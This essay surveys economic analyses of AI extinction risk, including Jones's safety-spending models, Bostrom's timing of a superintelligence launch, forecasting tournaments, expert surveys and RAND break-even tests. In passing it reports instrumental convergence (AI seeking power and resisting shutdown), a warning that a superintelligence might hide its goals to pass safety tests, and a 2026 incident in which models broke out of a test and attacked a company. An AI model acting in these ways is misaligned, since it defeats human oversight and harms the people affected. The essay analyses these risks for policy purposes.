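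The economist Joshua Gans heard Jones present the work and objected, in *i think we will be ok*, that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. If so, a government could easily give up several percent of GDP through delay, a cost that Jones's model leaves out. Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, so a government can't choose its safety budget and the pace of AI separately.

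Researchers also disagree about whether superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would kill us. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that Jones and others assume the harm without examining what incentives such an AI would have to help or hurt people. Examining those incentives could justify a lower p, but it wouldn't show how much a safety programme achieves.

### Covid-19, asteroids and the price of a life

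Jones took his first benchmark from Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP responding to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. He admitted that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. In earlier work on the pandemic, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%.

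People who stayed home during the pandemic were partly protecting themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, pointed out that a country can't keep protection from extinction for itself. If the United States restricted its own AI industry, other countries might even take more risks to get the economic benefits. Lashkari added that Covid was visibly killing people and that the cost of the response was fairly clear. He suggested climate change as another comparison, where the US spends about 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on prevention.

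Chevalier preferred to look at asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimated that NASA's work on deflecting them cost at most $3 billion and halved a yearly risk to the US population of about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that avoids about 4,100 expected American deaths, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's baseline uses $7.5 million for a life ten years from now. Replacing that with Chevalier's figure gives a best budget of zero, even in his uncorrected model.

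This is good evidence that governments spend little on extinction risks, but weaker evidence about how much people value their lives. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 might have been willing to pay $200. Chevalier's inference assumes, as she acknowledges, that NASA could have bought more safety at the same price. She also suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority.

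The $10 million figure is based on small risks. Jones's 1% risk over ten years is at the upper limit of that range, and the 5 or 10% risk that would restore his large budgets is far above it. He partly allows for this by valuing each dollar more as people give up more of their income. The model also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, which Chevalier and Lashkari both question.

### Paying to remove the whole risk

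Growiec and Prettner reach much larger figures than Jones because they ask a different question. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must decide what to do about AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people. If the AI takes control, the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% as long as the AI shares human goals, but everyone may die if it doesn't.

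With a discount rate of 3% and η at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The economy doubles in less than three years, so even after this sacrifice people would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years and far richer soon afterwards. This makes the figure less strange than it sounds. With η above 1, the planner would give up almost all consumption.

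These figures are for removing the whole risk, and Growiec and Prettner include no term for how effective spending is. Their conclusion that the world is spending far too little on AI safety therefore still needs evidence that more spending would lower the risk.

They also ask when the planner should refuse to build the AI, as Jones did in a 2024 paper on growth and extinction. With η at 1.5, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would build the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build it. With η at 1, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 45%.

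The acceptable risk of 0.28% depends on a surprising assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner treat life as worth nothing at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that ratio, someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. With η at 1.5, such a person already has more than 99% of the welfare that any amount of money could provide, so they have almost nothing to gain from faster growth. If people today consume 100 times the minimum, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6%. The willingness to pay changes much less, from 87.5% of consumption to about 77%.

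### A budget for AI alone

The person in Jones's model can spend money on only two things, consumption and AI safety. The model therefore compares safety spending with buying another television or a better car, but not with malaria prevention or vaccines. Jones says that analysts could use the same framework for asteroids or climate change, and that other extinction risks would reduce the value of surviving AI. But his model leaves out the competition between these risks for the same budget, which Martin and Pindyck showed would matter if spending reached several percent of GDP.

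Jones assumes that spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. On that assumption, the spending would save 20 million expected lives among everyone now alive, at about $1.5 million each. The mosquito nets in the earlier example saved a life for $5,000, so the same money would save about 300 times as many people if nets could keep saving lives at that cost. The first billion dollars spent on AI safety might do far more good per dollar than the average over a whole year's GDP, but Jones's formula gives no reason to expect this.

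## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

A government can also try to lower the risk from AI by making developers wait, which gives researchers more time to find and fix the dangers. Jones's spending model leaves out the benefits that people lose during such a delay. In 2026, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning that AI might cause human extinction, made a calculation that focused on this loss. He found that people alive today may gain from launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) early, even if there is a substantial chance that it kills everyone.

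### What growth and longer lives are worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) had already weighed AI's benefits against the risk of extinction. In its model, society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year it runs. Society should leave it on until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the 10% gain to the 1% risk. Americans now value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

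How fast it rises depends on η, which here measures both aversion to risk and how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. If η is 1, the AI should run for 40 years, and society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold increase in consumption. If η is 2, the AI should run for only four and a half years, which would raise consumption by 57% with a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, society should never switch the AI on at either value of η, because the ratio is then 5, less than the 6 that Americans already place on a year of life.

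In a second version, society chooses once between ordinary growth of 2% a year and an AI that might kill everyone at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Unlimited wealth adds little when η is 2 or more because money can improve a life only so much. With η at 2, a year of unlimited wealth is worth only a sixth more than a year at today's American standard of living. The value of extra years of life has no such limit. Jones assumes AI could halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. That would justify a risk of about one in four, even if AI added nothing to incomes.

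In Jones's model, society must choose between launching AI now and never launching it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause usually did slightly more harm than good because it postponed very fast growth. It helped only when η was low and either society discounted the future little or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. But in the best case it raised the value of the future by 3.3%, while the losses were about 0.4%.

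### Forty years of life against 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts years of life rather than money. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and considers only people alive now. Half of them are younger than about 30, and life expectancy is roughly 73, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could stop ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

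If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If people could expect only 60 years with superintelligence, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%.

The limit stays high even if the medical gains are quite uncertain. Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of delivering the 1,400 years, and people otherwise live their usual 40. The average is then 176 years and the limit is 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the limit is still 25%. An unlikely but enormous gain dominates the average and favors taking the risk, whereas Weitzman's theorem favored caution because the unlikely, enormous outcomes were losses.

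### How long to wait

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. A patient might postpone the operation if surgeons were getting better at it, and his timing model asks how long humanity should wait for the same reason. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

- p₀ is the chance of extinction if the launch happened today.
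- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that chance. If the risk falls by 5% of its current level each year, r is 0.051.
- m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.07%.

If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. The best delay is then 8.8 years, by which time the risk is still 32%. Another year of research would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points, but each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a 68% chance of a very long life. That expected loss roughly cancels the benefit of the lower risk.

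| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the danger is extreme, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

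The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. By Bostrom's count, 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76% of the population. In his model, 2.5% die each year from the start, although most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. Putting 0.76% into the formula extends the best delay from 8.8 years to about 28, but that is too long because today's population would age and die faster during the wait. If their death rate rose to 1.2%, the best delay would be about 20 years.

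People of different ages would also want different dates. With the same 50% risk, an 80-year-old who has a 5% chance of dying each year should want to wait only about six months, while a healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom argues that a policy that prioritizes the worst-off should favor an earlier launch, because old and sick people have the least time left and the least to lose.

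Discounting can move the launch date earlier or later. The next table again starts from a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. It compares no discounting with a pure time preference of 3% a year, which is Bostrom's middle case and twice the rate Nordhaus used.

| Life after the launch | Best delay without discounting | Best delay at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as today | 8.8 years | 15.3 years |
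| Twice as good | 8.5 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 8.3 years | 0.5 years |

If superintelligence only makes life longer, most of its benefits come decades from now, when people would otherwise have died. Discounting the future shrinks those benefits but hardly reduces the loss from being killed at launch, so it favors waiting. If superintelligence also makes life much better, that improvement starts at launch, which gives people who discount the future a reason to want it sooner.

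Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers have built the dangerous system and can study it in confinement, perhaps with the system's own help. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan relies heavily on the burst of progress, which nobody has measured, and on the system staying confined while researchers study it.

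### Future people, consent and other routes to long life

Bostrom's calculation gives future generations no weight. Suppose instead that together they count ten times as much as everyone alive now, and that a delay does them no harm. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best delay grows from 8.8 years to about 90. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays that made extinction less likely could be worthwhile.

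Jones found a case in which caring about future generations seems to favor taking the risk, but only if society must launch now or never. Giving those generations much more weight lowered the highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7% to 3% with η at 2. If AI also halved the death rate, the extra weight raised the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. If society can launch later, they can have the longer lives at a lower risk.

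Bostrom has told critics that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a sound moral outlook, and that the implications of each part are worth working out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause and said that Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, but a figure like 97% is easier to repeat than the assumptions behind it.

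The comparison with surgery also leaves out a moral difference. A patient agrees to the operation, and if it fails, the patient's family and country live on, whereas launching superintelligence would risk the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

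Another critic pointed out that the formula counts only the expected share of people who die. It therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 97% of people for certain and letting the rest live 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second a monstrous crime, even though it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that he never meant 97% as an acceptable risk, only as the highest risk at which launching would still raise life expectancy. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. That is a fair point about who does the killing, but it doesn't address the concern that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones also treats extinction and separate deaths alike, but acknowledges that many people's instincts would lead to more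 cautious limits.

People who think about 70 years is enough for a full life would gain much less from an extra thousand years. Bostrom thinks they are mistaken, because extra years look unattractive today mainly when they bring illness and loneliness.

People might also come to live much longer without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, they become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Humanity could then wait 50 years for a safer launch, and each person would face about the same risk of dying during that wait as they do over ten years now. A critic complained that Bostrom treated this as a side case and never estimated how likely it was. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that progress had been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world.

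### Waiting to find out

Besides making a system safer, a delay can reveal whether it is dangerous. Suppose a launch is worth +10 if the system is safe and −100 if it is not, and there is a 5% chance that it is not. The expected value of launching now is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. If a year of testing would show whether the system is safe, the developer could launch a safe system and abandon an unsafe one. At a discount rate of 5%, the expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 10 ÷ 1.05, or about 9. The difference, about 4.5, is the option value of waiting.

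The test does not have to be very good to justify waiting. If it caught only half of unsafe systems and never rejected a safe one, waiting would still be worth 6.7. But if the developer learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth 4.3, slightly less than launching at once. Waiting is also less valuable if a rival might launch first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a less careful developer does so during the year, and that its launch has a 10% chance of disaster. That launch would be worth −1 on average, and the value of waiting for a perfect test would fall to about 4.

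Bostrom also models safety testing. His developer starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. In the model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. If we ignore the safety progress between tests, a single pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This assumes that dangerous systems usually fail. Häggström warns that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might hide them, in which case a pass would be very weak evidence of safety.

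### Learning from time or from use

Option value also matters for AI that threatens harms short of extinction. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled how fast AI should spread through an economy when some industries cannot give it up later. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding they harm learning. The model starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is disastrous, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

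An industry should adopt AI once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it. In the main example, half of the industries that adopt AI cannot abandon it, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because they assume that more capable AI does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of AI's value in the distant future, so a few years of delay matter less. If the damage is small compared with output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. The waits are long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so industries lose little at first by keeping the old one. Companies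 would still adopt the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or temporarily banning it in the industries where it could do the most damage.

Their model assumes that society learns about the danger even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only through use. In a simple case of his model, AI brings benefits worth 1 a year, with a 15% chance that it also does damage worth 10 a year. Using it everywhere for one year reveals whether it is harmful, at an expected loss of 0.5 (1 − 1.5). In the second year, people keep AI only if it is harmless, which gives an expected gain of 0.85. Because this gain exceeds the first-year loss, they should adopt AI everywhere immediately. If they could not give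 it up after discovering the harm, they should not adopt it at all.

With an 8% chance of harm, the best first-year policy is full adoption if people can reverse it and about 64% of full adoption if they cannot. Gans's argument is strong for harms such as disinformation, which governments can observe and respond to. People could not learn from extinction after it happened, so the argument applies to extinction only if experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.

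### Climate policy and the cost of a year

Climate policy also involves irreversible losses on both sides. Much of the carbon dioxide we emit stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to act early. But there is also a reason to wait, because a government can't recover the money it spends on wind farms if warming turns out to be mild. Suppose a programme of emission cuts costs $100 billion and prevents $180 billion of damage if the climate is very sensitive and $40 billion if it is not, with equal odds. Acting now gains $10 billion on average.

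If the government could learn which case it faced before spending, and lost nothing by waiting, it would spend only in the bad case, and its average gain would be $40 billion. But emissions during the wait do damage that later cuts cannot prevent. If late action prevented only $110 billion of damage in the bad case, the average gain from waiting would fall to $5 billion, and the government should act now.

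A launch that ends in extinction is even harder to undo than carbon emissions. But in climate policy the irreversible loss from caution is mostly money, while in Bostrom's calculation it is the lives of people who die during the wait. If a safe superintelligence would eventually prevent almost all deaths, about 62 million lives are lost for each year of delay. A year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people alive today as would die because of it. That is eight times the reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from their $400 billion package. If superintelligence would only prevent a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

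### How a pause could backfire

These calculations assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but nobody fully controls it. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Governments might exempt military projects and push AI towards destructive uses. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, AI could advance suddenly when the ban ended, leaving people less time to adapt. And a pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when it would help more.

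Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would carry a greater risk of military exemptions and empty paperwork. An international ban with inspections might prevent those exemptions, but it would be harder to end, and its enforcers would need powers that they could abuse. He sees more promise in a limited deal, such as the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Häggström worries more that Bostrom's calculation will encourage the heads of AI companies, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to race ahead.

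A temporary pause could also become permanent. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, waiting 8.8 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to 774. If the chance of a permanent ban is more than about one in ten, launching at once would be better on average for people alive today. But someone who gives great weight to future generations would prefer even a permanent ban to a 50% chance of extinction, unless superintelligence made the future more than twice as valuable.

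## RAND's break-even test and the dispute over probabilities

Bostrom calculated launch dates for starting risks from 5% to 80% because nobody knows which figure is right. Published estimates of the danger from AI range even more widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it below 0.01% (*The Economics of p(doom)*), while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts it at 99% (Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). The table adds estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament, the forecasting website Metaculus and Toby Ord, whose figure Shulman and Thornley used. It also includes estimates from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

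| Source | Outcome caused by AI | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Existential catastrophe | No date | Below 0.01% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament specialists | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or close to it | 2100 | About 3% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 | 10% |
| Hinton | Extinction | No date | 10–20% |
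| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Yampolskiy | Existential catastrophe | No date | 99% |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. Amodei's bad outcome could leave most people alive, and an estimate with no end date should be higher than one that covers only the years to 2100. But LeCun and Yampolskiy would still give different probabilities even if they used the same definition.

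Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resist being switched off. The experts who knew least about AI safety also worried least about catastrophe. The survey doesn't show whether learning the arguments makes experts more worried or whether only worried experts bother to learn them.

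### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a careful early test of whether discussion would bring the estimates together. The organisation that became the Forecasting Research Institute recruited over 200 people to forecast for four months. Some were specialists in particular dangers. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars a year or two ahead. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

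They finished about as far apart as they started. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists the main results. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| AI risk | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
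| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups differ by a factor of about eight on extinction by 2100 and by a factor of 200 on extinction by 2030.

Both groups made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. The superforecasters have the better record, but when the Forecasting Research Institute checked the questions that had resolved by then, it found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the groups. It also found no link between accuracy on those questions and views about extinction.

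So the check gives us no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. It does make the 2022 figures look out of date, because people who expected slow progress may have given low risk estimates for that reason. But faster progress doesn't settle whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and a forecaster who misjudged the Olympiad could still be right about extinction.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

A larger and more recent exercise produced much higher numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

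The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If governments and companies instead made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. All 24 estimates stayed above 5%.

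The tournament's specialists had given only a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Most of this difference probably comes from how catastrophe was defined. The tournament counted an event that killed about 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues counted one that killed a million, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

These thresholds differ a hundredfold in monetary terms. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, while the financial threshold is $100 billion. A fall of ten percentage points in the chance of catastrophe could therefore be worth $10 billion or $1 trillion, depending on which catastrophe the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already did that much damage.

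Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results into an overall probability of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But they never asked for a combined probability, and the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons.

The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves, and only about a fifth of the people the team invited directly completed the survey. Each expert also gave probabilities only for the risks in their own specialty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They argue that their results agree with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a tenfold error can turn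 a benefit-cost ratio of 3 into 0.3.

The description of the safer world leaves the biggest gap for a cost-benefit analysis. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept it brief, so different experts probably imagined different policies. The researchers did not ask what those policies would cost or which would work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most established rules for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That gives funders a good reason to look for remedies, but they still have to find one that works.

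### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They considered three ways to get a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with house fires, but there is no set of similar planets on which to count AI catastrophes. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers use physics to predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they thought made vague feelings look more precise than they are. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a similar complaint, that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

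A forecaster's good record doesn't help much here, because forecasting contests barely penalize mistakes about rare events. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and what happened. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and doesn't happen. A forecaster who said 1% loses 0.0001 points, and one who said 0.1% loses 0.000001. That difference is too small to notice in a contest with a few hundred questions, but the 1% forecast would justify spending up to ten times as much on prevention.

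Narayanan and Kapoor also objected on political grounds. According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable for policy, authors argue*, governments need reasons they can defend in public, especially for costly regulations. A company put out of business by a new law can fairly ask where the 5% came from.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* had already replied in 2023 that doing nothing about a contested risk is also a choice. Its example was the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that the shuttle might not be safe to launch in cold weather, though they had no large trials to prove it. NASA launched anyway, and all seven people on board died.

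This seems right but incomplete. A government that refuses to put a number on the risk and then spends nothing has acted as if the number were low. But Boisjoly's team had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, which is much better evidence than anyone has about superintelligence. They were also asking only for a delay until the weather warmed up, which would have done little harm. I find Narayanan and Kapoor persuasive about measures that would cost trillions of dollars, but much less so about a research budget.

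Other critics are confident that the risk is tiny. In November 2026, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues wrote in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse "should be minuscule". They argue that the danger depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that there is no good evidence that anyone will build it soon. Hinton and others had predicted in a recent paper that AI would fully automate AI research by 2028 and then improve very rapidly. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress could stall for lack of chips, data or a breakthrough in cognitive science. They add that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI because nobody knows how to build it.

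They also reject the evidence from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They say OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks, so OpenAI was at fault and the models did not "go rogue" in any meaningful sense.

The point about bottlenecks is a fair objection to anyone who is sure about 2028. But it supports uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, and Hattiangadi and colleagues don't explain how they get from "highly uncertain" to "vanishingly slim". Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds AGI in the next decade and a 5% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The overall chance is 1 in 200. To lower that to 1 in a million while keeping the 5%, we would have to put the chance of AGI at 1 in 50,000. The fact that nobody knows how to build it yet is not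 enough to justify such a low number, because people have often built things that nobody could have given a roadmap for ten years earlier.

Their account of the Hugging Face incident is also less reassuring than they intend. A model can do damage without having humanlike intentions or moral responsibility, and people worry partly about companies that remove safeguards and supervise badly.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, published in January, ten months before the article, the philosopher Chappell (2026) objected to confident dismissals of AI risk. He finds it hard to tell whether people who dismiss the risk think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. He considers both positions unreasonable, because high stakes and uncertainty together justify caution and research.

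People who are confident that the risk is high also need to defend their estimates. When a reader asked Häggström for the calculation behind his double-digit estimates, he replied that the problem was too complicated for an exact one. He thinks the situation as a whole points strongly to extinction as the default outcome if we build superintelligence soon. That may be a reasonable judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing probabilities on this kind of judgement.

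### How much must a programme achieve?

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes why the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for AI safety. If mathematicians can lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, Gowers writes, that would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1% is only a supposition. Break-even analysis avoids supposing a reduction by working out the smallest one that would make the money worth spending:

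required reduction in probability = cost ÷ loss

To break even, a $10 billion research programme meant to prevent an AI accident that would cost $1 trillion must lower the chance of the accident by 1 percentage point. If the programme is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 183 million Americans, and we value each life at $10 million, the loss is $1.83 quadrillion. The programme then has to lower the chance by only about 1 in 183,000.

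The $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's budget had a stricter threshold of 1 in 65,000 for the same number of deaths. The difference is a factor of three, which comes entirely from their lower value of a life and their discounting, and it is small compared with the disagreement over the risk itself.

The dispute over the probability of catastrophe still matters even though the formula doesn't contain that probability, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. The next table shows how much of the risk the $10 billion must remove.

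| Chance of the event without the programme | Share to remove: $1 trillion accident | Share to remove: 183 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tenth | 1/18,300 |
| 1% | All of it | 1/1,830 |
| 0.1% | Impossible | 1/183 |
| 0.01% | Impossible | About 1/18 |
| 1 in a million | Impossible | Impossible |

Someone who puts the chance of the larger catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can therefore both support the programme if they think it would remove at least 1/183 of the risk. Even LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% doesn't rule it out. Hattiangadi and colleagues could reject the programme without discussing the research only if "minuscule" means a chance of less than about 1 in 183,000.

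The required reduction is an average over everything the programme might do. If the research has only a one-in-ten chance of achieving anything, it must lower the risk by 1 in 18,300 when it does. The research could also do harm. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 50,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction is then 1 in 250,000, which is too small to pass the test.

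The tournament forecasts can also be used to calculate what share of the risk a programme must remove to break even. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* estimates the value to the US government of removing a hundredth of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. With the superforecasters' probability of 0.73%, a life valued at $7 million and a 3% discount rate, that value is $8.4 billion, so a $10 billion programme would have to remove about 1.2% of the risk. With the specialists' 5%, it would have to remove less than 0.2%. These figures assume that a catastrophe kills 10% of people, the minimum to count as one, so the true requirement may be lower.

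### RAND's two studies

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for government, has used this approach twice for AI. In an October 2025 report, it explored what must be true for different ways of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to be worth their cost. In March 2026, it applied break-even analysis to a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), RAND examined whether the investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

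The break-even calculation depends on which of the three approaches a government is paying for. Prevention makes a disaster less likely, so the required reduction in probability is the cost divided by the loss. Mitigation and response make a disaster less harmful, so the required saving is the cost divided by the probability. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on backup systems for hospitals and banks in case of an AI accident. If the chance of the accident is 5%, the backups must save $200 billion when it happens. If the chance is 0.5%, they must save $2 trillion, which is more than the total loss from a $1 trillion accident. Disagreement about probabilities is therefore harder to avoid for mitigation than for prevention.

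Including AI's benefits can change the result even more. If research made AI reliable enough for hospitals and banks to use it more, and this raised American output by a thirtieth of 1% for one year, the gain alone would repay $10 billion. The programme would then pass the test even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe.

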